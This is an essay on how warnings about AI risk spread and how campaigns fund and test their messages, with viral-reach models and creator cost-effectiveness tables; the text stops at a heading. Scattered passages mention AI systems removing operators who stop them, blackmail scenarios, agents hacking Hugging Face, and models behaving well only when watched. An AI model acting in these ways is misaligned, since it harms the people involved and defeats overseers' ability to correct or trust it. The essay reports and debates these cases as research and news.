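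The correction made clear that no drone had killed anybody and no software had done anything. The story still illustrated an argument AI researchers had made for years, that a system rewarded only for hitting targets has a reason to remove whoever stops it. Hamilton still considered that outcome plausible. But the story spread because it seemed to report a real event.

Checking a claim against its source catches only some errors. Careful readers could have spotted the problem with the blackmail headlines by opening Anthropic's report. That would not have worked for the drone story before the correction, because the original source was wrong. Both stories are famous examples that people chose because they went wrong, so they don't show how often coverage of AI research misleads.

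### Was Coxon's claim accurate?

Critics of the coverage in September 2026 mostly accused it of vagueness, not falsehood. The computer scientist Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that "AI" is far too broad a word for what the researchers fear. He thinks the danger comes from one type of system, a language-model agent with hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run unsupervised for days. Most uses of AI are nothing like this. He cites OpenAI's scan of tens of millions of records from its coding agents, which found no high-severity incidents.

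If Newport is right, the public has learned to fear AI in general when it should oppose one kind of product, which he thinks companies could stop developing while losing almost no revenue. However, Evan Hubinger's post, which Newport quotes, mentions the lack of a plan for superintelligence, meaning future systems more capable than today's agents. Newport does not believe that language-model agents can become superintelligent on their own, so he and Hubinger disagree partly about the future of the technology, and clearer reporting would not settle that. Newport's own title also shows how caveats disappear, since Hubinger had said that AI could kill everyone and had not threatened anybody.

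Forlini objects that Coxon's message was more likely to produce anxiety than change, because it didn't tell people what to do. A friend of hers who covers arts and culture asked her in a group chat what to do about the impending apocalypse. Forlini wishes Coxon had named projects to shut down, leaders who should resign or laws to pass, and had published emails or screenshots. She also quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting".

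The sixth post in Coxon's thread suggested a remedy, a temporary ban on improving models. But most of the coverage quoted the first post, and probably far fewer people read as far as the sixth. Viral spread can distort a message in this way even when the author leaves nothing out, because people share only part of it.

Coxon's defenders reply that he correctly described what the people building AI believe. Besides Hubinger and Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. This is good evidence that some insiders hold these beliefs, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true.

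The claim needs qualifying even as a statement about beliefs. All three people who confirmed it work on safety, a field that attracts people who are worried about AI. The average from the 2023 survey is also compatible with wide disagreement among AI researchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The number of views cannot show how common the belief is at the leading companies, but an anonymous survey of their staff would.

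### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Another complaint is that viral warnings about extinction distract people from harm AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three experiments, they randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines about catastrophic risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

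The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Worries about immediate harms did not consistently fall:

| Effect of catastrophe headlines on views of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
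| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction (second experiment) | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction (second experiment) | +0.11, not significant |

The corrections account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some would look significant by chance. The one result that supports the distraction theory, a 0.42 drop in the expected impact of immediate harms, did not appear again in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

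This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make individuals care less about discrimination or job losses. It doesn't test whether extinction warnings displace those issues in newspapers and legislatures, where displacement seems most likely because space and time are limited. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Washington Post that money flowing to opposing camps had turned AI safety into something politicians either embrace or resist, and that this weakens responses to AI's effects on civil rights. Testing her claim would require tracking news coverage and bills before and after a major warning, for instance to see whether bills on algorithmic discrimination stalled after September 2026.

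The experiments also used short headlines and measured opinions immediately afterwards. Months of coverage about extinction could have a different effect, and might draw attention to AI's other problems as well.

### Alarm and violence

Some people in the AI industry say alarming messages are dangerous in themselves. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, insiders including the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote.

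The argument has some force, because a tiny effect on each viewer can add up across a huge audience. If 42 million people saw Coxon's thread, as in the earlier illustration, and it moved one in ten million of them towards violence, that would be about four people. A message that presents extinction as certain, names the companies responsible and leaves out any lawful remedy also gives an unstable person more of a pretext than one that gives a probability and proposes a treaty. So the loss of caveats and remedies could increase the risk of violence even if it hardly changes average opinion.

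But one attack is very weak evidence. Many people read the book, and someone inclined to attack a technology executive might well seek out writing that condemns the industry. A post about the book doesn't show whether the book caused the attack, encouraged it or had no effect. Lehane's company has an interest in discrediting calls for regulation, and campaigners have an interest in denying any link.

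Attacks are too rare for experiments to measure whether a message causes them, but experiments can measure whether it makes people more willing to justify attacks. Stray and colleagues found that their altered feeds had no effect on people's stated support for partisan violence. Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI warnings. It would need to compare a warning that gives a probability and a legal remedy with one that gives neither, because the dispute is partly about how people warn, not only whether they should.

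## How should a campaign spend money when it cannot foresee hits?

A campaign that can't tell which of its warnings will spread can still choose how many to release, how much to spend on each and what to do when one succeeds. A few messages get most of the views, so these choices mainly affect the campaign's chance of producing one of them.

### What more attempts buy

Suppose again that reach is lognormal, with a median of 10,000 views and a standard deviation of 1 in log₁₀. If a campaign releases *n* messages, the best one is on average *m* standard deviations above the median, where *m* is the same expected maximum as in the previous section's model. The best message therefore typically reaches 10,000 × 10^*m* views. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for *m* that works from two draws to a hundred million:

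*m* ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

| Messages released | *m* | Typical reach of the best one | Chance that at least one passes a million views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 146,000 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 740,000 | 37% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 million | 90% |

The best of 100 still varies a good deal. In about two-thirds of such campaigns it would get between 1.2 and 8.6 million views.

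Repetition alone is unlikely to produce a post with a hundred million views. That is four standard deviations above the median, so only about one campaign in 300 would get there with 100 attempts, and an even chance would take about 22,000. A messenger whose posts typically get a million views would need about 30 attempts for an even chance, so finding a better-known messenger can help far more than making extra attempts.

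The calculation also assumes that everything affecting reach varies independently from one attempt to the next. But posts from one account share its followers, which cut the variance from 1 to 0.7 in the earlier illustration. With the lower variance, the best of 100 posts would typically get 1.25 million views.

### Many cheap attempts or a few good ones?

Spending more on each message can raise median reach. Suppose $100,000 pays for either 100 videos at $1,000 each or ten at $10,000 each. The best of 100 typically gets 322 times the median, and the best of ten gets 35 times the median. The ten expensive videos therefore do better only if the extra money raises their median reach at least 9.3-fold, from 10,000 views to 93,000.

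| Choice on the same budget | Increase in median needed if the standard deviation is 1 | Increase needed if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 expensive message instead of 10 cheap ones | 35-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 10 instead of 100 | 9.3-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 100 instead of 1,000 | 5.4-fold | 2.3-fold |

Making many cheap messages suits a campaign that has made few so far and whose results vary widely. Better production makes more sense if the campaign already releases many messages, or if its reach is steady because it pays each time a message is shown. If the goal is total views rather than one big success, spending ten times as much per message is worthwhile when it raises average reach more than tenfold.

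These figures do not account for accuracy. If appealing warnings tend to be less accurate, larger batches increase the bias described in the previous section. Fact-checking is therefore worth paying for on every attempt, including the cheap ones.

Gwern (2026) argues in *Top-k Reading* that each reader has time for only an author's best few pieces. If someone reads the ten best pieces by an author who has written 100, a new piece of random quality has a 10 in 101 chance of entering the top ten. Counting the times it misses, the expected improvement over the tenth-best piece is only 0.05 standard deviations. Polishing a piece that people already read instead brings a small but certain gain.

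Gwern concludes that polish is most worthwhile when strangers will see only one or two pieces, when they agree about which are best, and when the work stays relevant for a long time. A campaign would therefore do better to polish an introductory video that newcomers will find for years, and to publish a reply to the day's news quickly.

### Reading a past hit

After a success, funders naturally want to pay the same people to do it again. Part of any success is luck, which doesn't carry over. If a share *r* of the variance in reach comes from things that stay the same between attempts, such as the messenger's following and skill, then

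expected result of the next attempt = *r* × result of the last one

with both results measured in standard deviations above the median. Suppose *r* is 40%, close to the 42% of variance that a poster's past record explained in Martin and colleagues' Twitter data. A video with a million views is two standard deviations above a median of 10,000. The next one is expected at 0.8, which is about 63,000 views.

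The forecast is uncertain. About two-thirds of such follow-ups would get between 7,600 and 520,000 views, and one in ten would pass a million again. Those few raise the average to about 590,000. A funder who backs a hundred people with one hit each can plan around that average, but one who backs a single person should expect closer to 63,000 views.

A long record is better evidence than one hit. If a creator's last ten videos averaged one standard deviation above the median, typically reaching 100,000 views, luck has mostly cancelled out. The next video is expected to land 0.87 standard deviations above the median, at 74,000 views, which makes this creator a slightly better choice than the one with a single million-view video.

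AI in Context, the YouTube channel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, shows both the fall after a hit and the limits of the rule. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the channel's first long video had 8.9 million views by December 2025 and its second had 2.7 million. People watched each for a little over nine minutes per view, so the second got less attention because fewer people started it.

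But the team had expected only 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. Applying the 40% rule to a baseline of 27,000 would have given a forecast of about 280,000 for the second, which got ten times as many. The baseline was probably too low, and the first video had also brought subscribers to the channel. The second video had less time to collect views, so the true drop was smaller than the difference in view counts.

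In *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the team said it would use the second video to test whether it knew how to make a successful one, and would expand if the video did well. This is sensible because two strong results are much harder to attribute to luck than one.

Subscribers gained from a hit may not stay interested. *Evaluating the effect of viral news on social media engagement* (2024) compared engagement before and after viral events. When a viral event followed sustained growth, it was usually the final burst before attention settled at a lower level. Viral events did more for accounts whose audience had been losing interest.

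### Test, then scale

A campaign can try several versions of a message on small audiences and spend most of its money on the best one, instead of relying on past hits. It has to decide how many versions to test and how many people should see each one.

Suppose a campaign can afford 75,000 test views. Viewers react to its average idea 5% of the time, and the ideas' true reaction rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The campaign divides the views equally among its ideas and picks the one with the highest measured rate.

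| Ideas tested | Views per idea | Expected true reaction rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 7,500 | 7.3% |
| 75 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 750 | 100 | 7.7% |

A campaign that tests only ten ideas can measure each one almost perfectly but has few to choose from, and if it tests 750, the winner is often an average idea that got lucky. The best plan is to test a number in between, using smaller tests than most people would consider reliable.

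The case for many small tests is stronger when a few ideas are far better than the rest. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020). As *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises it, firms with such heavy-tailed ideas should test many of them on small samples instead of running a few very precise experiments. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) estimated the value of dividing 250 million test units among different numbers of ideas. The best number of ideas was several orders of magnitude higher than in current practice, where each test uses several million units.

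That estimate assumes a large supply of untested ideas that cost nothing to try. Titles, thumbnails and opening lines come close to this, and Upworthy tested them on its readers. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* reports that, in the channel's experience, large text works well, graphs do surprisingly well, and the host's face helps only sometimes. Whole videos cost far more, so a campaign should test fewer of them, perhaps as scripts or short clips.

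Persuasiveness is also cheap to test, though a small test tends to exaggerate the winner's lead. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson showed each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk and asked whether it had made them more concerned, on a scale from −1 (less) to 3 (much more). Twenty were friends and family, and recruiting the other 80 cost $125.71. A story about humans gradually losing control scored 1.88, compared with an average of 1.50, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

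A campaign choosing one of Wilson's texts should still choose the story, but expect a smaller advantage. The average scores varied 1.67 times as much as they would by chance alone, so only about 40% of that variation was probably real (0.67 / 1.67). That makes the best guess for the story's lead over the average text 0.15 points instead of 0.38. Wilson also had no control group and asked people to judge their own change of mind, which probably inflated all four scores.

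Testing before release can improve a message's appeal but not its luck. If appeal has a variance of 0.2, as assumed earlier, even a perfect test of ten versions would raise typical reach only about fivefold. A campaign can learn more by releasing several messages and watching how they spread in the first hour, when forecasts improve sharply, before choosing which to promote.

### Buying the first audience

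*Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts and Peretti, 2007) advises companies not to count on long chains of sharing. It recommends "big-seed marketing", in which a company buys a large first audience through advertising or a mailing list and makes the message easy to share. Sharing then adds people at little cost, even if the reproduction number (R) is well below 1.

The three campaigns they describe show how much the size of the seed audience matters. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) give the full counts in a longer version of the article:

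| Campaign | Seed audience | R | People added by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition for gun control | 22,582 | 0.58 | 31,590 |
| Donations after Hurricane Katrina | 7,064 | 0.77 | 23,544 |
| Tide Coldwater detergent | 960,954 | 0.04 | 40,679 |

The detergent advertisement was by far the least shareable, but it gained the most viewers from sharing. A seed audience of nearly a million is expensive to reach unless the company already has their email addresses.

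Watts and colleagues also report that at a contest for websites designed to spread, a room of specialists failed to predict which of 60 entries would get the most page views. They add that creators of successful viral projects can rarely repeat their success, and that a company might need dozens or hundreds of attempts to get one hit.

Their best example combines several attempts with a paid audience. The advertising agency JWT bought all the advertising space on the Huffington Post for a week and ran seven advertisements. It paid for 30,175 views and got 188,669 more from sharing and free publicity. One advertisement received 144,161 of the 218,844 total views, although JWT had paid for only 4,073 of them. The campaign received 7.3 total views for each paid view, but without that advertisement the figure would have been 2.9.

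If JWT had noticed the winner early and put all its paid views behind it, the same rate of sharing would have produced about 1.07 million views. That estimate is too optimistic because the winner's R of 0.97 was partly luck. A link from one prominent website would raise an advertisement's measured R, and JWT could not have relied on getting another. Promoting the leader would probably still have produced more views than splitting the paid views evenly.

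Liu-Thompkins found in *Seeding Viral Content* that the better the message is, the less a large seed audience matters. The R formula gives the same pattern, because a message with a higher R needs fewer seeds to reach a given total. Liu-Thompkins also found that people with very many connections were not ideal seeds, and that it was better to start with people who had strong ties to the source. A campaign may therefore get more from its own committed supporters than from strangers with larger followings.

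These studies mostly concern email, links and advertisements. On a recommendation feed, a paid audience helps only if its reactions lead the platform to show the post to others. Viewers who did not choose to watch usually react less, and paying to reach the wrong viewers could cause the software to rank a good message lower.

### How AI safety groups spend

ControlAI's experience fits the advice to buy a large first audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the group's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, up to April. One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million, each roughly 200 times the channel's total.

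Nobody has published what ControlAI paid, so the cost per view is unknown. The two collaborations may also be its most successful. Some of SciShow's audience might have heard about AI risk from Green anyway, since he has interviewed Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his personal channel without sponsorship.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other dangerous technologies, spreads its money more widely. Its digital media accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. Funding many creators gives the institute many chances at a hit, and if it renews grants according to results, it is also testing before it scales up. It has not published how views are distributed among the projects.

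The Frame Fellowship invests in creators. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an account by the programme's founder, reports that its first cohort of 11 creators, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces in eight weeks and got an estimated seven million views. The average was about 27,000 views per piece. If views were spread as unequally as in the lognormal illustration, the median piece got about 1,900.

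The fellowship's main lesson was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", which means making more videos, testing more ideas and getting feedback sooner. This is good advice when outcomes are noisy. The fellowship's success stories are weaker evidence because they describe the fellows who did best. One creator's average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000. But if fellows' averages had changed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log₁₀, the luckiest of 11 would still have grown about ninefold. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would be more informative.

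*Meet the Fellows* lists 14 members in the second cohort, including a former CNBC correspondent, a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN, and the founder of a media company with over a million subscribers. Several worked with AI safety organisations during the programme. Hiring people with long records reduces the risk of paying for one lucky hit. The programme ran from 7 September to 15 November 2026. Coxon resigned the day after it began, so any rise in the fellows' view counts could be due to the surge of interest in AI that followed.

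### Minutes watched per dollar

Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, published the first open comparison of this kind of spending in September 2025. Austin Chen works at the funding platform Manifund, which had supported several video projects and wanted to know what its money achieved. They modelled the exercise on GiveWell, which compares charities by cost-effectiveness. Their measure is

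quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

which they divide by cost. *Qa* is the value of the audience, with 1 for a random person. *Qf* is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early and well-known AI safety YouTuber. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants to convey. They assumed that viewers watch a third of a video unless the creator supplied better data. Costs include unpaid work at market rates, minus income from advertising and sponsors.

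Good channels produce an estimated 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. YouTube and Super Bowl advertisements each buy about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar. Channels that earned money from their videos did best, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

A reader calculated views per dollar from the study's spreadsheet, then a score that weights views and minutes equally. An average channel would score about 1.

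| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species (Drew Spartz) | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
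| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

The table doesn't show whether cheap or expensive videos are the better choice. AI in Context spent $126,000 on its first video, while others spent $10,000 to $20,000 per video, yet it got about as many views per dollar as AI Species. Chen had expected cheap videos to do better. But Rational Animations, which spent $4.4 million in total, ranked near the bottom.

A channel's views can depend on very few videos. Three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war drew about 12 million of the Future of Life Institute channel's 17 million views. The study's spreadsheet listed the institute's podcast, which had only about a million views, or 2 per dollar instead of 35. AI in Context's entire result came from one video. Drew Spartz put the total cost of his channel, AI Species, at $200,000, so the study can have counted at most about seven million views for it. His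 "murder" video alone later reached ten million.

### What the critics disputed

Creators and other readers challenged the estimates in comments on the forum version of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. Trazzi pointed out that the minutes for his TikTok clips were too low by a factor of ten. Miles estimated that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, because it left out his videos on the Computerphile channel and put his costs at $1 million, when his grants came to about $300,000. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include ten years of Miles's time. Errors this large exceed most of the gaps between channels.

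Several readers objected that minutes watched do not measure changed minds. A video by the channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives, and about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails. Trazzi, who had spoken to ControlAI staff, reported that a ControlAI collaboration with the much larger channel Rational Animations got far more views but fewer emails. Abramovitch agreed that funders want thought and action, such as career changes, protests or letters to the government. But he defended minutes watched as an imperfect proxy for engagement, arguing that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less.

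Their disagreement over short videos depends on how quickly extra minutes lose value. Abramovitch said he would rather have five or six million people watch an hour than 100 million watch two minutes. This implies that an hour is worth about 18 times as much as two minutes, although it is 30 times as long. One critic suggested using the logarithm of minutes instead. If the value of watching *t* minutes is ln(1 + *t*), the 100 million short views are worth nearly five times as much as the hour-long ones. The choice between TikTok clips and documentaries depends on the true curve, which nobody has measured.

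Surveys could replace some of these guesses. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in the press, replied that his group asks people whether AI is an existential risk before and after they read one of the articles. On average, 22% changed their minds and still held the new view later. This measure is closer to what a campaign wants to know, although the group estimates its total effect using newspaper circulation, which overstates how many people read an article.

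The quality weights are also subjective. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, partly because all of the about 50 people he asked named Miles first. He asked nearly all of them at social events and a shared workspace popular with people interested in AI safety. He gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall weight of 0.2, while Trazzi estimated 2.7. Abramovitch replied that the weights reflect the funder's values and that anyone can copy the spreadsheet and enter different ones. This is a fair reply about *Qm*, which is a matter of values, but not about *Qf* or the size of an audience's influence, which are partly questions of fact.

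Selection bias is a more serious problem for a funder. The study covers channels that people could name, so it leaves out those that failed and measures the rest only after their hits. A reader recommended adjusting for how many videos a channel had made. Abramovitch answered that measuring past results is fairest, because every creator would predict growth, and that funders can make small grants and expand the ones that work.

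His answer is sound for renewing grants but not for estimating what a new channel will achieve. Mox, a San Francisco venue that planned a fellowship for 20 video creators, justified it with a figure of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar from existing channels. If two equally expensive channels fail for every one that succeeds, the average is 40. It would take 14 failures for every success to bring the average down to the 8 minutes that advertising buys. The figures therefore support funding creators even if they leave out many failed channels, but they don't support the particular ranking of channels.

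Paid promotion also raises doubts about what a grant adds. Trazzi noted that some podcasts buy views with advertisements, which shows in their unusually few likes per view, and argued that their minutes per dollar mostly reflect the price of advertisements. Abramovitch replied that the costs include promotion, and that a campaign may reasonably pay for distribution as well as production. Chen accepted that advertisements usually reach less interested people, but thought they might work to introduce AI risk to newcomers.

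Neither reply shows how many viewers a campaign would have had without paying. Many of the viewers may already subscribe to several AI safety channels, and would otherwise have watched another video on the same subject. A campaign could test this by promoting a random half of its videos and comparing unpaid views and new subscribers between the halves. It would need many videos, because views vary so much from one to the next. With 50 in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in log₁₀ views, it could reliably detect only an effect of about fourfold or more.

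## Should people who warn about AI repeat one message or try many?

A campaign that makes twenty videos could repeat one claim or make twenty separate cases for caution. Variety improves the chance that at least one video spreads, while repetition makes a claim familiar and easier to defend.

### How similarity wastes attempts

The earlier estimate of how far the best of *n* messages typically reaches assumed that each message succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the logarithms of their reach have a correlation of ρ. Each message's result, in standard deviations from the median, is then

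√ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

The shared part, which could reflect the week's news or the size of the account's following, is the same for every message, so releasing more messages doesn't improve it. Only the part specific to each message varies. The best message is therefore on average √(1 − ρ) × *m* standard deviations above the median, instead of the *m* it would be with no shared part.

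For 20 independent messages, *m* is 1.87. A correlation of 0.5 between the messages lowers it to 1.32. If the standard deviation of log₁₀ reach is 1, the best of 20 independent messages typically reaches about 3.5 times as many people (10^0.55) as the best of 20 correlated ones.

A correlation of 0.5 is easy to produce. In the first section's illustration, appeal accounted for 0.2 of the variance in reach and circumstances for 0.3, so messages that share both have a correlation of 0.5. With a median of 10,000 views:

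| What the 20 messages have in common | Correlation | Typical reach of the best one | Equivalent number of independent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 740,000 | 20 |
| The text | 0.2 | 470,000 | 13 |
| The messenger, timing and distribution | 0.3 | 370,000 | 10 or 11 |
| All of these | 0.5 | 210,000 | 6 or 7 |

In this illustration, changing the messenger and the timing helps more than changing the text. That fits the forecasting studies, in which a poster's past record predicted a post's reach far better than its content did.

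Trying varied messages mainly protects against total failure. The chance that at least one of 20 messages passes a million views is 37% if they are independent and 20% if their correlation is 0.5. Variety doesn't increase the expected total number of views, because each message has the same average whether or not it resembles the others. Similar messages tend to succeed together, so when at least one passes a million views, an average of 2.3 do at that correlation, compared with 1.2 for independent messages. Repeating one message works as well as trying 20 unrelated ones if its median reach is 3.5 times higher than theirs.

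### Other messengers, other audiences

Ten videos with a million viewers each could inform ten million people, but only if their audiences don't overlap. Janet Oganah, a creator in the first Frame Fellowship, posts mainly about AI and work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that about 70% of her audience are women and that she has viewers in the African diaspora, Britain, the United States and East Africa. She thinks her viewers might not otherwise hear from people who work on AI safety. Jobs also scored highest in the Seismic Foundation's message test, and extinction scored lowest.

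A larger experiment in variety was a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) partly funded. According to *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free on condition that they posted a short video every day. The organisers tried hard to convince them that they didn't have to mention AI at all.

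Most of the creators had no viral video, but Avisha NessAiver got more than six million views for one debunking misinformation about data centers' water use. A campaign about extinction would probably never have commissioned that video. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, made a video about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

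The arguments varied much less than the people making them. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that argued against taking extinction seriously, although an organiser said he would have encouraged such videos. People who apply to a camp called "Plz Don't Kill Us" may already be open to the idea. The organiser also acknowledged that fellows who admire the people in charge have a reason to agree with them. A movement can therefore have many messengers and formats but little variety in its arguments, even when nobody dictates what to say.

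### What repetition buys

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have seen or heard it before. But in a 1979 experiment by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, agreement with a message rose when people heard it three times instead of once, then fell when they heard it five times. A national campaign is unlikely to repeat a warning too often for most people, who may never see any particular warning twice, but it could easily do so for its own followers.

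Evidence from real campaigns is less direct. Melanie Wakefield and colleagues reviewed mass-media health campaigns in 2010. They concluded that such campaigns can change behaviour, and called for longer, better-funded ones so that enough people would see or hear them. This supports persistence, though a persistent campaign can still vary its advertisements. Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments in which American political campaigns tested 617 advertisements in 2018 and 2020. Some advertisements persuaded more people than others, but common theories of persuasion did not predict well which ones would. This favours trying several versions before repeating one. Neither study compared a campaign that repeated one message with a campaign that used many.

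A single message also makes a clearer demand. A legislator who gets 1,000 letters asking for one bill knows what the writers want. If those letters were split evenly among 20 bills, the legislator might see no clear request.

Opponents can also choose which version of an argument to answer. If each message has a 2% chance of containing an embarrassing mistake, 20 different messages have a 33% chance of containing at least one. One message repeated 20 times has a 2% chance, and the campaign can put 20 times as much effort into checking it. But any mistake in that message is repeated all 20 times.

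The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, hired the broadcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later because of one remark. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

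### A title that states the whole argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, shows how one blunt claim can spread. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can specify what the systems will want. They argue that a superintelligent AI would take the resources people need to live. They conclude that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they say they are not exaggerating for effect. Reviewers and interviewers, including hostile ones, repeated the claim whenever they named the book.

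At one point the book had about 5,000 pre-orders. After its release, it ranked seventh among print and e-book nonfiction and eighth among hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Those ranks compare it with other books on sale that week and don't give total sales.

MIRI (2025), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, reports that millions of people viewed interviews with them. It also lists endorsements of their book, whose one message drew support from people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the economist Ben Bernanke. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned.

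Critics disagreed sharply about the book. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found it compelling and could see no way to avoid the outcome it describes. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk*, complained that AI technology had changed completely since 2008 while Yudkowsky's conclusions had not. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on how engineers built the AI, only on how capable it became and whether anyone could fix its goals. That answer is coherent, but a claim repeated unchanged for years can look as though no evidence could change it.

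One reader's experience shows both effects of the title. Williams (2026) writes in *Book review* that the title struck him as so hyperbolic that he left a free copy unread. He eventually read the book because he kept seeing it mentioned and people he respected recommended it. He praised its explanations but disliked its certainty, and he called books like it polarising. He also thought its proposals lacked the confidence of the rest of the book. MIRI had published a draft treaty on the book's website, but the title contains a warning and no demand, and readers may not look further.

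Repeating only the book's title would also present one side's conclusion as settled, when AI researchers are on average far less certain of extinction than Yudkowsky and Soares. Some supporters instead think other AI safety advocates wasted the book's momentum by qualifying its message. They would rather shock people first and explain later, but the explanation may never reach those people.

It is hard to tell what the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* changed. In a retrospective one year on, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) note that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. Some members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking, though politicians have little reason to tell an author otherwise. Concern about extinction rose in YouGov's polls over a period that included the book's launch, but also a lot of other AI news.

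MIRI's own approach is more varied than the title suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, when a grantmaker asked what MIRI had that better-connected groups lacked, it answered "moral clarity". But the employee in the fundraiser discussion described its projects as long shots, many of which fail, with "the occasional home run". For 2026, MIRI planned to make less new material and to help others warn their own audiences.

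### Ideas that are risky on their own

Some true statements can do harm when people hear them without the rest of the argument. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has described two kinds he would rather people not spread in isolation.

Karnofsky imagines someone trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The friend accepts only the first point, because it is easier to grasp, and rushes to make sure that the right country builds AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen several times, and he worries about it most among people in national security.

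The second message is that AI is dangerous, without an explanation of how. People may again conclude that their own side must get it first. They may also focus on an easily understood danger and relax too early when engineers appear to have solved it. Karnofsky fears that training could teach AI systems to behave well only when someone might catch them misbehaving, so tests would be falsely reassuring.

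A historical case supports the first worry. Transformer reports that Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned about these dangers, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. The founders also had other motives, and companies would probably have built powerful AI without the book.

Karnofsky would rather spread the idea that an AI with its own goals could threaten everybody, including the people who build it, because that gives nobody a reason to race. He also wants people to hear that companies should show a system is safe before releasing it. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* passes his main test because it implies that the builders would die too, but it doesn't explain how this would happen, and he also warns against very simplified slogans. Shumer's essay about the speed of AI progress is closer to the kind of message he fears.

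### The least cautious person decides

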